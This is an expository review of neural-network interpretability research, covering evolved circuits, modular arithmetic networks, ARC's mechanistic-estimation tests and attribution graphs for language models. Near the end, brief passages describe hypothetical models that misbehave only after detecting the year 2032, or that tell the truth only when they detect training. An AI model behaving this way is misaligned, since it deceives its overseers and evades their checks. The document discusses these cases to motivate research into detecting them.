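The analysis took a lot of work for such a small network. Beer had presented parts of it in 1996, and the full account fills most of a 35-page paper. He writes that fully characterising the dynamics of the 16 variables is still impossible, though he thinks this is usually unnecessary because the agent visits only a tiny fraction of its possible states. He found the most revealing view by trying different combinations of variables. There are 560 ways to choose three variables from 16, but about 166 million ways to choose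 three from 1,000. The best view of a larger system might also require variables that don't correspond to the activity of any single neuron.

Beer analysed one agent, the best from 14 evolutionary runs, and left open whether other agents evolved for the same task work the same way. He and his colleagues had already found general principles for another task, walking, but only after studying many evolved circuits.

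In *Forces, Fields, and the Role of Knowledge in Action*, Andy Clark calls Beer's analysis a tour de force but doubts that the approach will extend to more sophisticated minds. He imagines a child playing the same task as a video game, who might make a wrong move and know at once that it was wrong. Beer's agent has no judgement separate from its movements, so nothing in it corresponds to this knowledge. Clark suspects that explaining the child would require describing some internal states by what they represent. This is a reason not to assume that a bigger version of the same analysis would explain a person, though it does not count against Beer's account of his own agent.

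### Varying goals and costly connections

Most experiments with genetic algorithms use a single, fixed goal. A forum post, *Evolution of Modularity*, describes their typical results as "a mess" and asks why natural selection so often produces modular designs when simulated evolution does not. Kashtan and Alon suggest in *Spontaneous evolution of modularity and network motifs* (2005) that the difference comes from how goals change over time.

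Suppose a circuit has four inputs, A, B, C and D, and must report whether A differs from B and C also differs from D. Later the goal changes, and the circuit must report whether at least one of the pairs differs. A modular circuit, with one part that compares A with B, another that compares C with D, and a third that combines the results, can adapt by changing only the third part. A circuit that mixes all four inputs might perform equally well on the first goal, but would probably need many changes to meet the second. The modular circuit therefore has an advantage each time the goal switches.

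Kashtan and Alon evolved networks under goals that varied in this modular way, with each new goal combining the same smaller tasks differently. They found that the changes seemed to guide the population towards networks close to good solutions for every goal, and that these seemed to be the modular networks. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen add that when the task never changes, selection favours strategies that rely as heavily as possible on one environment, as Robby's use of walls does.

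This explanation depends on the goals sharing smaller tasks. If each new goal had nothing in common with the last, selection would have no reusable parts to preserve. Kuorikoski and Pöyhönen think cognition probably evolved under goals that varied in a modular way.

Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, propose a different source of modularity, selection for fewer connections. Connections in a brain take up space and use energy, but most simulations do not penalise them. Networks that Clune and colleagues selected for both performance and fewer connections evolved to be more modular than networks selected for performance alone. A useless link between two modules does not harm performance, so only selection for fewer connections favours removing it. This fits McKay's finding that removing idle links could make many non-modular solutions modular.

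Whether evolved networks become sparse and modular also depends on how mutations work. *Mutation rules and the evolution of Sparseness and Modularity in Biological Systems* compares mutations that add a random number to the strength of a connection with mutations that multiply the strength by a random number. Multiplication barely changes a connection that is already close to zero. Doubling a strength of 0.01 only raises it to 0.02, whereas adding 0.5 raises it to 0.51. Weak connections therefore tend to stay weak under multiplication, and the networks become sparse. When certain groups of inputs affected only certain groups of outputs, multiplication also produced modular networks, while addition did not. The researchers consider multiplication the better model of biological mutation.

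Varied conditions might also prevent the kind of dependence Thompson found in his chip. He proposed testing every candidate circuit on about ten chips from different batches, each at a different temperature, so that no circuit could succeed by exploiting the quirks of one chip. A circuit that worked on all of them would also be easier to study, because an investigator could copy it to another chip and expect it to behave the same way.

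### Two networks that draw the same skull

The experiments described so far compared evolved systems with one another. *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning* (Kumar, Clune and colleagues, 2025) compared evolved networks with networks trained by gradient descent to do exactly the same thing. The evolved networks came from Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents of the next 15. Visitors had no target and followed whatever they found interesting. One of the pictures they eventually reached was a skull.

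A small neural network draws each picture. It takes the position of a point and outputs that point's colour, so running it for every point produces the whole image. These networks are unusually easy to inspect because one picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and researchers can draw a similar picture for each neuron inside it.

Kumar and colleagues rearranged the evolved skull network into ordinary layers without changing what it computed. They then trained a network with the same layout, starting from random weights, to copy the skull by gradient descent. The two pictures look identical, but the networks are very different inside. In the evolved one, the left and right sides match from the early layers onwards, and different neurons correspond to the outline, the eyes, the nose and the mouth. In the trained one, most neurons show an irregular patchwork, and the two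 sides do not match until the final layer.

The networks also respond differently to changes in their weights. Adjusting one weight in the evolved network may open the skull's mouth or make it wink. Kumar and colleagues report that changing any weight in the trained network produces only meaningless distortions. So although both networks give the same output for every input, it is much easier to say what would happen if a weight changed in the evolved one.

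From this comparison they develop the fractured entangled representation hypothesis, which is that networks trained in the usual way to meet a specific objective tend to be "fractured" and "entangled". A fractured network handles a single concept with several disconnected mechanisms, as the trained network does with the two sides of the skull. In an entangled network, things that should be independent affect each other. For example, changing someone's hair colour in an image generator might also change the leaves in the background.

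The trained network may still be orderly in a way that is not visible one neuron at a time, because its features might be spread across combinations of neurons. Kumar and colleagues looked at combinations of neurons and changed many weights at once in random directions, and still found the network disordered. This makes hidden order less likely but does not rule it out. Their closest comparisons also cover only three pictures, and they chose which weight changes to show in the paper, though they published the full set.

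The researchers call Picbreeder a toy domain, do not claim that it is a better way to train networks, and accept that other uses of gradient descent might produce much less disorder. As a future experiment, they suggest training a network to draw many skulls, which might lead it to represent the symmetry they share. Training it to draw only one does little to encourage this.

Kumar and colleagues have weaker evidence about large language models, because most of it comes from the models' behaviour. GPT-3 correctly added up a list of pencils, pens and erasers but not a list of chickens, ducks and geese. GPT-4 got both right. The researchers acknowledge that GPT-4 may have developed one general way of adding, or may simply have learned to handle more cases separately. Its behaviour cannot settle which, just as nobody could tell the two skull networks apart by their outputs.

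### Selection and gradient descent compared

Picbreeder differs from ordinary training in several ways besides its use of evolution, so the skulls don't establish that evolution produces order and gradient descent produces disorder. Its networks started small and grew gradually, so later features could build on earlier ones. Symmetry appeared among the skull's ancestors long before anything that looked like a face. People also chose which pictures to breed, and people tend to like symmetrical pictures. Because they chose among mutated copies of earlier pictures, they may have favoured families of networks in which small changes had attractive results. Such selection would directly favour networks whose weights are easy to interpret.

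An older experiment helps to separate these explanations. Kumar and colleagues report that Woolley and Stanley (2011) ran Picbreeder's evolutionary algorithm with existing Picbreeder images as fixed targets and no people guiding the search. The resulting networks had significantly more neurons and connections than the originals. This hints that having a fixed target affects a network's disorder more than whether evolution or gradient descent adjusts the weights, though a larger network is not necessarily more disordered.

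The other experiments mostly support the same conclusion. Genetic algorithms produced Robby's tangled rules when the goal stayed fixed and Kashtan and Alon's modular networks when it varied. Clune and colleagues changed the result by penalising network connections. Varied goals may also make trained networks easier to analyse, since Méloux and colleagues found fewer rival explanations of a small network when they trained it on several logic gates at once.

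The search method still has some influence, since mutations that multiplied weights produced modules and mutations that added to them did not. Gradient descent also adds to each weight, so it seems closer to the second kind. But it adds a calculated amount, whereas the mutations were random, so the result may not carry over. None of these experiments isolated the effect of the method, which would require running evolution and gradient descent with the same goals, penalties and starting networks.

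For now, the goals and penalties that shaped a system seem a better guide to how orderly it will be than whether it was evolved or trained. By that measure, language models are a mixed case. They learn a huge variety of tasks that share subtasks, which may favour reusable parts. But standard training may discourage large weights without penalising each connection. Some researchers have begun to train language models with sparse connections.

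## Attempts to account for every part of a small trained network

Randall Beer needed most of a 35-page paper to explain 14 evolved neurons. Other researchers have tried to explain small networks trained by gradient descent just as thoroughly, and some have proposed ways to test whether an explanation is complete.

### Adding on a clock

Modular addition wraps round, as on a clock, where three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), Neel Nanda and colleagues trained a one-layer transformer to add on a clock of 113 hours, using 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible sums. It first memorised those sums, and only much later began to get the others right.

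Nanda and colleagues found that the network places each number on several circles. On each circle, it works out the angle of the sum from the angles of the two numbers, a and b, and gives every possible answer c the score cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113), where k is how many times the numbers wind round the circle. The right answer scores 1, but on any one circle the nearest wrong answers score 0.998, so a little noise could cause a mistake. The network therefore adds the scores from five circles. The near misses differ from circle to circle, so only the right answer scores well on all five.

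When the researchers removed these five waves from the network's output, its performance collapsed, but removing everything else improved it. The waves accounted for about 95 per cent of the variation in the output, leaving the rest unexplained. To add two angles, the network also has to multiply sines and cosines, but most of its units can only add up their inputs and replace negative totals with zero. The researchers showed that the units' outputs resembled the right products, but not how the weights produced them.

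Ziqian Zhong and colleagues (2023) found that some networks do the same task by a different procedure, according to IAIFI, an American institute for AI and physics. They called the procedure above the Clock and the other one the Pizza. A Pizza network finds the midpoint between the two numbers' positions on the circle. On an ordinary clock face, the midpoints of 10 and 3, 11 and 2, and 12 and 1 all lie in the direction the hour hand points at half past twelve. The midpoint of 9 and 4 lies in the opposite direction. All the pairs that add up to 1 therefore have midpoints on a single line through the centre, and pairs with a different sum have midpoints on a different line. To find the sum, the network only has to identify which line the midpoint is on.

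This doesn't work for numbers directly opposite each other, such as 10 and 4, because their midpoint is the centre, which is on every line. Using several circles helps, since numbers that are nearly opposite on one may be close together on another. Zhong and colleagues also found networks that used neither procedure but something more complex. So even a perfect explanation of the first network would not have explained how networks in general do modular addition.

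### From explanations to proofs

Someone who understands why a network gets the right answers should be able to prove that it does without running it on every input. Jason Gross, Rajashree Agrawal and colleagues tried this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers that pick the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Running a network on all 64^4 (about 17 million) possible inputs proves exactly how accurate it is, but requires no understanding of how it works. The researchers devised 102 proof strategies, many of which used what they had learned about the networks to avoid some of this computation, and tried them on 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding, and more faithful understanding led to guarantees closer to the true accuracy.

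The main obstacle was a large number of small irregularities in the weights. Suppose that 1,000 of them can each raise or lower a score by 0.01. Unless someone can show how they combine, a proof has to allow for the worst case, in which they all push the same way and change the score by 10. If their directions are unrelated, they will mostly cancel out, and the total change will typically be about 0.3. A network can therefore be very accurate even though the best short proof guarantees much less.

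In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Chun Hei Yip and colleagues (2024) filled part of the gap in the account of modular addition. They found that the units in Pizza networks approximate an integral, the area under a curve, with each unit contributing the area of one rectangle. They used this to set an upper limit on the units' error without checking every input. Their explanation covers only Pizza networks trained on modular addition.

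An alternative to proof is to look for a good estimate. In *max of k Heuristic Estimator*, Wu (2024) tried to estimate the average probability that a network that picks the largest of several numbers gives to the right answer. When making an estimate, researchers can treat stray effects as unrelated until somebody finds a reason to think otherwise. Researchers at the Alignment Research Center (ARC) had set out this approach in 2022 in *Formalizing the presumption of independence*. Such an estimate can be wrong, but it doesn't require assuming the worst about everything unexplained.

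### Two tests for an estimate

In January 2026, ARC published AlgZoo, whose networks have between 8 and 1,408 weights. ARC's standard for explaining them is a mechanistic estimate of their performance, but an estimate can be deduced from a network's structure and still be very poor. For example, a network choosing between ten positions at random would be right 10 per cent of the time. Giving 10 per cent as the estimate without looking any further would count as a mechanistic estimate, though a crude one.

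ARC's more practical test compares an estimate's error with the error of sampling for the same amount of computation. AlgZoo's 432-weight network, trained to find the second-largest of ten numbers, takes about 2,900 multiplications to run once. Running it on a thousand random inputs takes 2.9 million multiplications and typically gives a measured accuracy within 0.7 percentage points of the true value. A mechanistic estimate passes if it is at least as close for the same amount of computation. A single estimate might be close by luck, so ARC suggests adding noise to the weights to create many altered networks, then averaging the squared error across them.

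ARC conjectures that some mechanistic method can always pass this test if it receives suitable advice about the network, which might be a record of how training arrived at the weights. ARC published this conjecture, called the matching sampling principle, in *Competing with sampling* (2025). Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, give the intuition that checking things blindly should never be better than choosing deliberately what to check. They also note that the conjecture is bold, because it implies that someone could work out how often one chess-playing network would beat another by reasoning about the rules and the networks' strategies, without having them play any games.

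ARC's stricter test, surprise accounting, measures in bits how much good luck an explanation assumes. A result with a 1 in 2 chance counts as one bit, a result with a 1 in 4 chance counts as two, and so on. Each convenient result in the explanation's checks adds bits, as does any gap between the estimated and true accuracy of the network. ARC considers a network fully understood when the total is no greater than the number of bits of optimisation that training used to select it.

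Suppose someone checks a network's answers to 1,000 yes-or-no questions, finds them all correct, and offers this check as an explanation of the network's success. Each answer had a 1 in 2 chance of being right by luck, so the explanation contains 1,000 bits of surprise. If the network has ten weights, each stored in 32 bits, training can have put at most 320 bits into it. Most of the network's success would still look like a coincidence, so the list of answers is not a full explanation.

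### Ten weights

AlgZoo's network of ten weights finds the position of the second-largest of two numbers, which is just the smaller one. It reads the numbers in turn and has two hidden units, whose values carry over from one number to the next. ARC's researchers understood it well enough to build a version by hand that never makes a mistake. If the hidden units hold p and q when the next number x arrives, their new values are

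p′ = max(0, −p + q + x) and q′ = max(0, p − q − x).

After the second number, the network scores the first position p − q and the second q − p, and outputs the position with the higher score.

Both units start at 0. If the numbers are 3 and 1, the 3 sets p to 3 and leaves q at 0, because −3 is negative. The 1 then sets p to max(0, −3 + 0 + 1) = 0 and q to max(0, 3 − 0 − 1) = 2. The scores are −2 for the first position and 2 for the second, so the network correctly chooses the second number. For any two numbers, the network scores the first position by subtracting the first number from the second, and the second position by subtracting the second number from the first.

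The trained network does nearly the same thing, but its weights are slightly off, so it has an error rate of about 1 in 13,000. To count the surprise in their explanation of that rate, ARC's researchers reviewed every check they had made. They had checked whether each of the ten weights was positive or negative, and whether each of the four weights linking the hidden units to one another was larger or smaller than 1 in size. These 14 yes-or-no results count as 14 bits. In four of the six regions of possible inputs, they had checked which of the two numbers counted for more, which adds 4 bits. In the other two, the numbers had to count almost equally, to within about one part in 2^11, so each match adds 11 bits, for another 22.

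The total is about 40 bits, so random weights would pass all these checks only about once in a trillion tries. The estimate was almost exactly right, so it left hardly any surprise to add to the total.

ARC thinks training plausibly supplied about 40 bits of optimisation, because it probably had to make the numbers count almost equally in those two regions. ARC did not measure this amount independently, so the conclusion that the researchers fully understand the network rests partly on judgement, even in the easiest case.

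Going through the regions one by one would not work for a much larger network. Each hidden unit is either on or off at each step, and different combinations of these settings can give different regions. The 432-weight network has 16 hidden units and reads ten numbers, so it has 160 settings and up to 2^160 combinations, though many can't occur. Its weights take up fewer than 14,000 bits. A list of checks covering every region could contain far more surprise than training could account for, and would take far longer to produce than a sample.

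### Thirty-two weights and 432 weights

ARC next studied a network with four hidden units and 32 weights, which finds the second-largest of three numbers and is right 98.5 per cent of the time. ARC's researchers noticed approximate symmetries in the weights, which let them cover several regions with one calculation. They produced two estimates that required different amounts of work and roughly matched the efficiency of sampling. They think they "more-or-less" fully understand this network, though they are less sure than with the smaller one. They also used what they had learned to build a version by hand that is right 99.99 per cent of the time.

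The researchers have not managed to explain the network with 432 weights, which is right 95.3 per cent of the time. They made good progress on five of its 16 hidden units, numbered from 0. Units 2 and 4 together keep track of the largest number so far (or zero, if all the numbers are negative). After the network reads 2, 5, 9 and 4, for example, unit 2 holds about 9, the largest number before the last one. Unit 4 holds about 0, because the last number did not raise the maximum.

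Three other units use this information. Unit 7 holds the maximum minus the latest number, which is 9 − 4 = 5. Unit 6 does the same calculation but leaves out the number just before the latest one. Without the 9, the maximum is 5, so unit 6 holds 5 − 4 = 1. Unit 1 instead leaves out the 5, the number before the 9. The maximum is still 9, so unit 1 holds the same value as unit 7. The difference between units 6 and 7 therefore shows that 9 was the largest number, and unit 6 also carries information about the size of the second-largest.

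ARC's researchers extended this idea to build a network by hand that leaves out each of the ten numbers in turn. It is right 99 per cent of the time, but it has 22 hidden units, while the trained network has only 16. The researchers could not match most of those 16 units to units in the hand-built network, so they still did not know how the trained network does the task.

The five units were easier to understand because they have no strong connections to most of the others. Most of the remaining 11 are more densely connected, so an analyst cannot study a few of them separately. Simon's work on nearly decomposable systems suggests why this matters. The descriptions of the five units are also only approximate, and they become less accurate as they get more complicated. An estimate also has to explain why the network fails about once in 21 tries, since someone who knew only that it looks for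 the second-largest number would expect it to always be right.

One outside analyst has since found that the largest and second-largest numbers so far, together with how long ago the largest appeared, account for about 99 per cent of the variation in what four of the units receive from the hidden layer. ARC had already described three of these units. The analyst had only partly worked out how the weights produce this pattern, and had not looked at ten of the other units.

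Another analyst, Keane, confirmed that unit 7 makes a fairly pure comparison with the largest number so far. Keane also found that the network reduces to a series of simple linear steps once someone knows which units are on at each point. But the steps depend on where the largest and second-largest numbers are in the sequence, and ten positions allow 90 arrangements. Removing almost any unit greatly reduced the network's accuracy, so an analyst cannot ignore the ones that are hard to understand.

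Neither analysis produced an estimate of the network's accuracy from its weights. ARC has publicly challenged other researchers to find a method that matches sampling on this network, and said it would consider such a method a major breakthrough. Nobody is publicly known to have met the challenge by early December 2026. When ARC announced a different contest in 2026, it still described good estimates for trained networks as challenging "even for tiny models".

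Some common excuses for this kind of failure don't apply here. The network has 16 hidden units, far fewer than the worm's 302 neurons, no measurements are missing, and the task can be explained in a sentence. But only a few people have looked for a short explanation of the network, so their failure isn't evidence that none exists.

### Estimates for networks that nobody has trained

ARC has had more success with untrained networks, whose weights are random. Wu and colleagues studied multilayer perceptrons of this kind with many units in each layer. They tried to estimate a particular network's average output over inputs drawn from a normal distribution, without running the network.

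The average output of a single unit is easy to calculate. Suppose the unit's input follows a bell curve with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the unit replaces negative values with 0. A standard formula gives its average output as 1/√(2π), or about 0.399. Estimating the average by running the unit on 1,000 random inputs would typically give an error of about 0.02.

In a network, the outputs of one layer become the inputs of the next, and they no longer follow a bell curve exactly. Wu and colleagues therefore calculate a summary of each layer's activity from the summary of the layer before. The simplest summary contains only each unit's average activity and a measure of the overall spread. A better one also includes how strongly each pair of units varies together. Further terms, called higher-order cumulants, describe how the activity differs from a bell curve. Each additional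 order of terms makes the estimate more accurate in a wide network but takes more computation.

They proved that, for a fixed number of layers and under some conditions on the units and the accuracy required, sampling needs more computation than their best method, by a factor proportional to the network's width. They also tested the method on networks with 256 units per layer. With two hidden layers, it was about 1,000 times as efficient as sampling, and with four, 10 to 100 times. With eight, the most detailed version did worse than sampling. These figures count arithmetic operations, but the method often took longer to run than sampling because ARC had not seriously tried to optimise the program.

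The advantage was greatest for rare events. In one test, the researchers estimated how often an output would exceed a high threshold, using about as much computation as taking 5,695 samples. Their estimates were typically within 30 per cent of the right answer, even for events with a probability of about 1 in 570,000. A set of 5,695 samples would have about a 1 per cent chance of including such an event.

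These results do not carry over to trained networks. In a wide random network, each unit adds up many unrelated contributions, so its activity stays close to a bell curve and a short summary is enough to describe it. Training changes the weights so that particular units work together, which can make some higher-order terms much more important. According to ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs*, the method would have to identify which of these terms to track. ARC hopes that advice updated after each training step could identify them. It compares the result for random networks to the base case of a proof by induction, and expects the inductive step to be much harder. It has also done some work on trained two-layer networks.

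A random network has not been selected to do a task, so it lacks what needs explaining in a trained one. The result is therefore good evidence that reasoning from a network's weights can take less computation than running it, but it is little help in judging whether anyone can analyse what training produces.

### The White-Box Estimation Challenge

In 2026, ARC and the company AIcrowd ran a contest to find better ways to estimate the average activity of units in random networks. Contestants wrote programs that estimated this from a network's weights, using a limited amount of computation. AIcrowd allowed any method, including sampling, though the organisers expected the best possible methods to avoid it.

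The first phase used networks with 32 layers of 256 units. According to AIcrowd's *Phase 2 of the ARC White-Box Estimation Challenge is live*, the best methods in that phase tended to be variations on sampling. *A Technique Census of Phase 1*, by the contestant jamesrahenry (2026), describes another contestant's experiment that helps explain why. The experiment gave a formula-based program the true averages and the true relationships between pairs of units at every layer. Even with this information, which a real entry would not have had, the program would have come only about fifth. To do better, it would have needed information about more complicated patterns.

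For the second phase, the organisers changed the networks to 16 layers of 1,024 units, partly to make ARC's kind of method more competitive, and the change worked. In September 2026, 504aldo, a contestant then about tenth on the public leaderboard, reported in *Everything we tried* that formulas were beating sampling by a factor of about 200.

The formula's advantage over sampling shrank in deeper networks, but less so in wider ones. jamesrahenry compared the two approaches at many widths and depths and posted the results in the forum thread *Bitter-lesson-pilled sampling-free propagator yielding 1.5e-5 raw MSE*. With 256 units in each layer, the formula's typical squared error was 2 per cent of sampling's at four layers and 37 per cent at 16, and the two were about equal at 32. With 1,024 units in each layer, the formula's error was still about a third of sampling's at 32 layers.

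Some of the successful formulas contain parts that their inventors cannot explain. To save computation, 504aldo replaced a large set of fourth-order terms with a single number for each layer, multiplied by quantities the program had already calculated. This roughly halved the error, but why it works is an open question. In the first phase, two teams separately found that multiplying a formula's answer by about 0.992 made it three times as accurate, but according to jamesrahenry, nobody can derive that number.

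Contestants found these numbers by fitting them to example networks, so the estimates are not deduced purely from the weights. The estimates also show that a program can estimate what a network does with less computation than running it would take, even if nobody fully understands the network or the program.

### Whether the standard is too strict

One reasonable objection is that people can understand a network well enough for most purposes without passing either of ARC's tests. Nanda and colleagues could predict which parts their network needed, although they could not derive its accuracy from its weights. Someone who knows what units 2 and 4 do in the 432-weight network can correctly answer many what-if questions about them. Anyone who only wants to know how accurate that network is can run it a thousand times in an instant. This objection is part of a wider dispute between advocates of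 ambitious and pragmatic approaches to interpretability.

Passing ARC's tests also differs from what many people mean by understanding. An account of a network might fail because small errors add up, even if it gives someone a clear idea of how the network works. ARC accepts that a computer might also pass with a calculation that no person could follow.

The reply is that a partial understanding may miss the part that matters. Running a network is a good way to find out how it usually behaves, but not how it behaves in rare or unfamiliar situations. In *Low probability estimation*, Hilton (2025) gives the example of an AI model that behaves normally until it detects that the year is 2032. No test that appears to take place in an earlier year would reveal the problem. An explanation that covers most of what the model does might not reveal it either, because the mechanism responsible would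 hardly ever affect the model's ordinary performance.

In *Returning to ARC* (2026), the organisation's executive director argues that someone who understood why a model does well in training could predict when it would stop doing well. For example, a model might tell the truth only because it detects signs that it is being trained. A numerical test also guards against the illusion of understanding that Ylikoski describes. A description of five units can feel like an explanation of the network, but trying to calculate the network's accuracy from it soon shows that something is missing.

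This is a good reason to want a strict standard for models that could do serious harm in untested situations, but less complete explanations may still be enough to find and correct a particular fault. ARC has also not shown that its methods could find a hidden mechanism like the one in Hilton's example. Its estimates for random networks assume that the inputs follow a bell curve, and no such formula describes everything people might type into a language model. Wu and colleagues list inputs of this kind as an unsolved problem.

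ARC's director describes its plan as depending on two bets. The first is that every pattern in a computation's behaviour has a good explanation, including those in trained networks. The director thinks this is very likely, because mathematicians and physicists have eventually explained almost every surprising result of this kind. The second is that finding an explanation is not much harder than finding the behaviour. If so, a process like gradient descent, which found the network's weights, might also find an explanation of them. The director puts the chance of this at less than 50 per cent, and the chance that ARC will achieve its most ambitious goals before AI systems make its researchers obsolete at about 10 per cent.

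## What has been explained in large language models

ARC's researchers have not yet explained a network with 432 weights, and a large language model has billions. Researchers who study language models therefore usually try to explain less, such as how a model produced one answer or what one of its parts does. They can test these explanations by changing the model. Since 2025, some have also published estimates of how much of the computation their explanations leave out.

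### From activations to a graph

A language model reads text as a series of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. Attention moves information between tokens, and multilayer perceptrons process the information at each token. Many units in the perceptrons respond to several seemingly unrelated things, which makes the model harder to analyse. The usual explanation is superposition, the idea that a model represents more concepts than it has units and so spreads each concept across many of them.

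Researchers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, present a way round this problem in *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). They train a second network, called a cross-layer transcoder, to imitate the model's perceptrons using many more units, which they call features. Training penalises the transcoder for using many features at once, so only about a hundred are active at each token. To label a feature, researchers read passages that activate it and look for what the passages have in common.

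The researchers then draw an attribution graph to explain a model's answer to one prompt. The graph contains the active features, the tokens of the prompt and the likely answers. Each link shows how much one of these contributed to another. If a feature has an activation of 3 and a connection of strength 0.5 to another feature, it contributes 1.5. These contributions add up because the researchers hold attention fixed at the values it had when the model answered. Wherever the transcoder fails to match the model, they add an "error node" to make up the difference. Nobody can interpret the error nodes, but they show where the explanation is incomplete. Even a short prompt can produce millions of links, so the researchers delete the least influential ones and group similar features by hand.

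Lindsey and colleagues applied this method to Claude 3.5 Haiku, using a transcoder with 30 million features. One prompt asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. In the graph, features for Dallas activated features for Texas, which combined with features for "capital" to produce "Austin". The model also used a shortcut that skipped the Texas step. The graph describes the transcoder's imitation of the model, so it is only a hypothesis about the model itself. To test it, the researchers suppressed the Texas features in the real model and activated California features found with a similar prompt about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The researchers could test this substitution only after finding which activations represented Texas.

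### How much the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples are successes, and they stress that even these cover only a small fraction of the model's mechanisms. In one example, the model represented "rabbit" as a possible rhyme before it began the line that ended with the word. They found planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. In the rest, either the model did not plan or the transcoder had no features for the words it planned.

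Ameisen and colleagues also measured how well a transcoder could replace the perceptrons of a smaller model with 18 layers. Without error nodes to correct it, the altered model's most likely next token matched the original's on 50 per cent of prompts. The researchers had excluded prompts that the original got wrong or answered with high confidence, so this figure is for fairly difficult cases, but the replacement was still a poor copy. Adding the error nodes makes the outputs match exactly, but only for the prompt the nodes were calculated from.

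Two scores measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. The completeness score is the average share of each node's input that comes from features and tokens, with more weight for influential nodes. The replacement score is the share of influence on the answer that can be traced back to the prompt without meeting an error node. Suppose an answer depends on a chain of three steps, and each step gets 80 per cent of its input from the previous step and 20 per cent from an error node. The completeness score is 0.8, but the replacement score is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 0.51. One example graph from Ameisen and colleagues scored 0.80 for completeness and 0.61 for replacement.

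Scores have since improved, at least on small models. *CLT-Forge* (2026), which describes a free library for training transcoders, reports completeness of about 0.95 and replacement of about 0.8 on GPT-2 and on a version of Llama with about a billion weights. A replacement score of 0.8 does not mean that researchers understand 80 per cent of a model. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) points out that a graph using all of a model's own units would have a perfect replacement score. Such a graph would have no error nodes, but it would be far too large to read and would not explain what any unit did.

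The scores are therefore meaningful only together with the size of the graph. Ameisen and colleagues drew one graph at several sizes. Its completeness score was 0.87 with 236 nodes, 0.70 with 55 and 0.58 with 27. A person could study the 27-node version in an afternoon, but its score is a third lower than that of the 236-node version.

Some omissions do not show up in the scores. Given the text "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", a model will predict "Sally". The graph shows that the prediction came from the earlier "Sally", but it does not explain how attention found the word that followed "Aunt" last time, because it treats attention as given. Similarly, when the model answered a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that it picked the option marked as correct, but not how it identified 1945 as the right answer.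 Ameisen and colleagues found that this made their graphs essentially useless for many prompts. Anthropic's researchers have since extended the method to trace where attention comes from.

The graph also leaves out some causes of an answer because it includes only active features. Claude 3.5 Haiku has features that make it decline to answer, and recognising a famous name suppresses them. To explain why the model invented facts about somebody, a researcher has to know why these features were inactive. The researchers found these features by comparing prompts about Michael Jordan with prompts about a made-up Michael Batkin, a method that works when someone already suspects what to compare.

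The most relevant test of a graph's ability to answer what-if questions is whether changing a feature has the effects the graph predicts. Ameisen and colleagues made the same changes in the original model and in the version that the graph describes. The effects were similar one layer later, but the differences grew from layer to layer, and the predicted sizes of the effects could end up badly wrong even when their direction was roughly right. The graph's predictions are therefore more reliable for nearby layers than for distant ones.

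An explanation can also go out of date. In *Circuit-Diff* (2026), researchers changed a single fact stored in a model and drew new graphs with the old transcoder. On prompts about that fact, the replacement score fell by a median of about 0.3, while completeness fell by only 0.06. On prompts about related facts that had not changed, neither score moved much. Further training of the transcoder on general text did not repair the damage. Companies often update their models, so even a complete account of one version might need revising wherever the next version differed.

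### Explaining a realistic failure

Most successful explanations concern short prompts that researchers chose because they were easy to study. Aghzal, Geva and colleagues (2026), in *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?*, tried to explain a failure that matters in practice. They gave a model with 7 billion weights control of a web browser and a list of the actions available on each page. In about a third of 2,071 steps, the model chose an action that was not on the list, such as typing into a search box that did not exist.

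The researchers trained a simple formula to predict from the model's activations, before it had written anything, whether it would invent an action. Given one invented action and one valid one, the formula would identify the invented one about 80 per cent of the time. They also corrected 85 per cent of invented actions by steering, which means adding a fixed pattern to the activations, but this spoiled 7 per cent of valid ones. In 1,000 steps with the same error rate, steering would correct about 277 actions and spoil about 47.

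The researchers were much less successful at finding the parts responsible. Their best attempt to fix the errors, by strengthening some components and weakening others, corrected only 8.9 per cent of them. No small set of components seemed to cause the problem, and the source of the information varied. In half of the valid steps, the model had used the same action before, so it could recover the action from its record of earlier steps even when the researchers scrambled the list.

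Steering is useful even without a full explanation. But it lost much of its effect when the researchers slightly changed how the prompt listed the actions. They knew that the pattern worked but not why, so they could not have predicted when it would stop working.

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, look for dependencies between a model's features across many prompts. They record the model's activations and use statistics to find which features help to predict which others. On benchmarks, the method was about as accurate as methods that intervene in the model, and it needed much less computation. They applied it to models with up to 9 billion weights. The method outlines which parts influence which, but is not intended to measure the exact effect of each connection.

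### A second look at single units

Several groups argued in late 2026 that a model's own units are easier to understand than researchers had thought, which would make transcoders unnecessary. Cammarata's *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* describes preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, a model with about 32 billion weights. Each unit can be active in a positive or a negative direction, which Cammarata counts separately. About 90 per cent of these directions had one main job, another 7 per cent had two related jobs, and only 2 to 4 per cent remained unexplained. In 2023, a project Cammarata started at OpenAI had found fewer than 2 per cent of the units in an earlier model interpretable.

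Cammarata thinks many of a unit's jobs look unrelated only because people have not seen how the unit developed. One unit began by detecting the letters "iy", grew to detect "diy", and then detected "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". The percentages depend on how weak an activation has to be before researchers ignore it, and on what they count as one job. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* describes the research as controversial. Cammarata works at Goodfire, an interpretability company.

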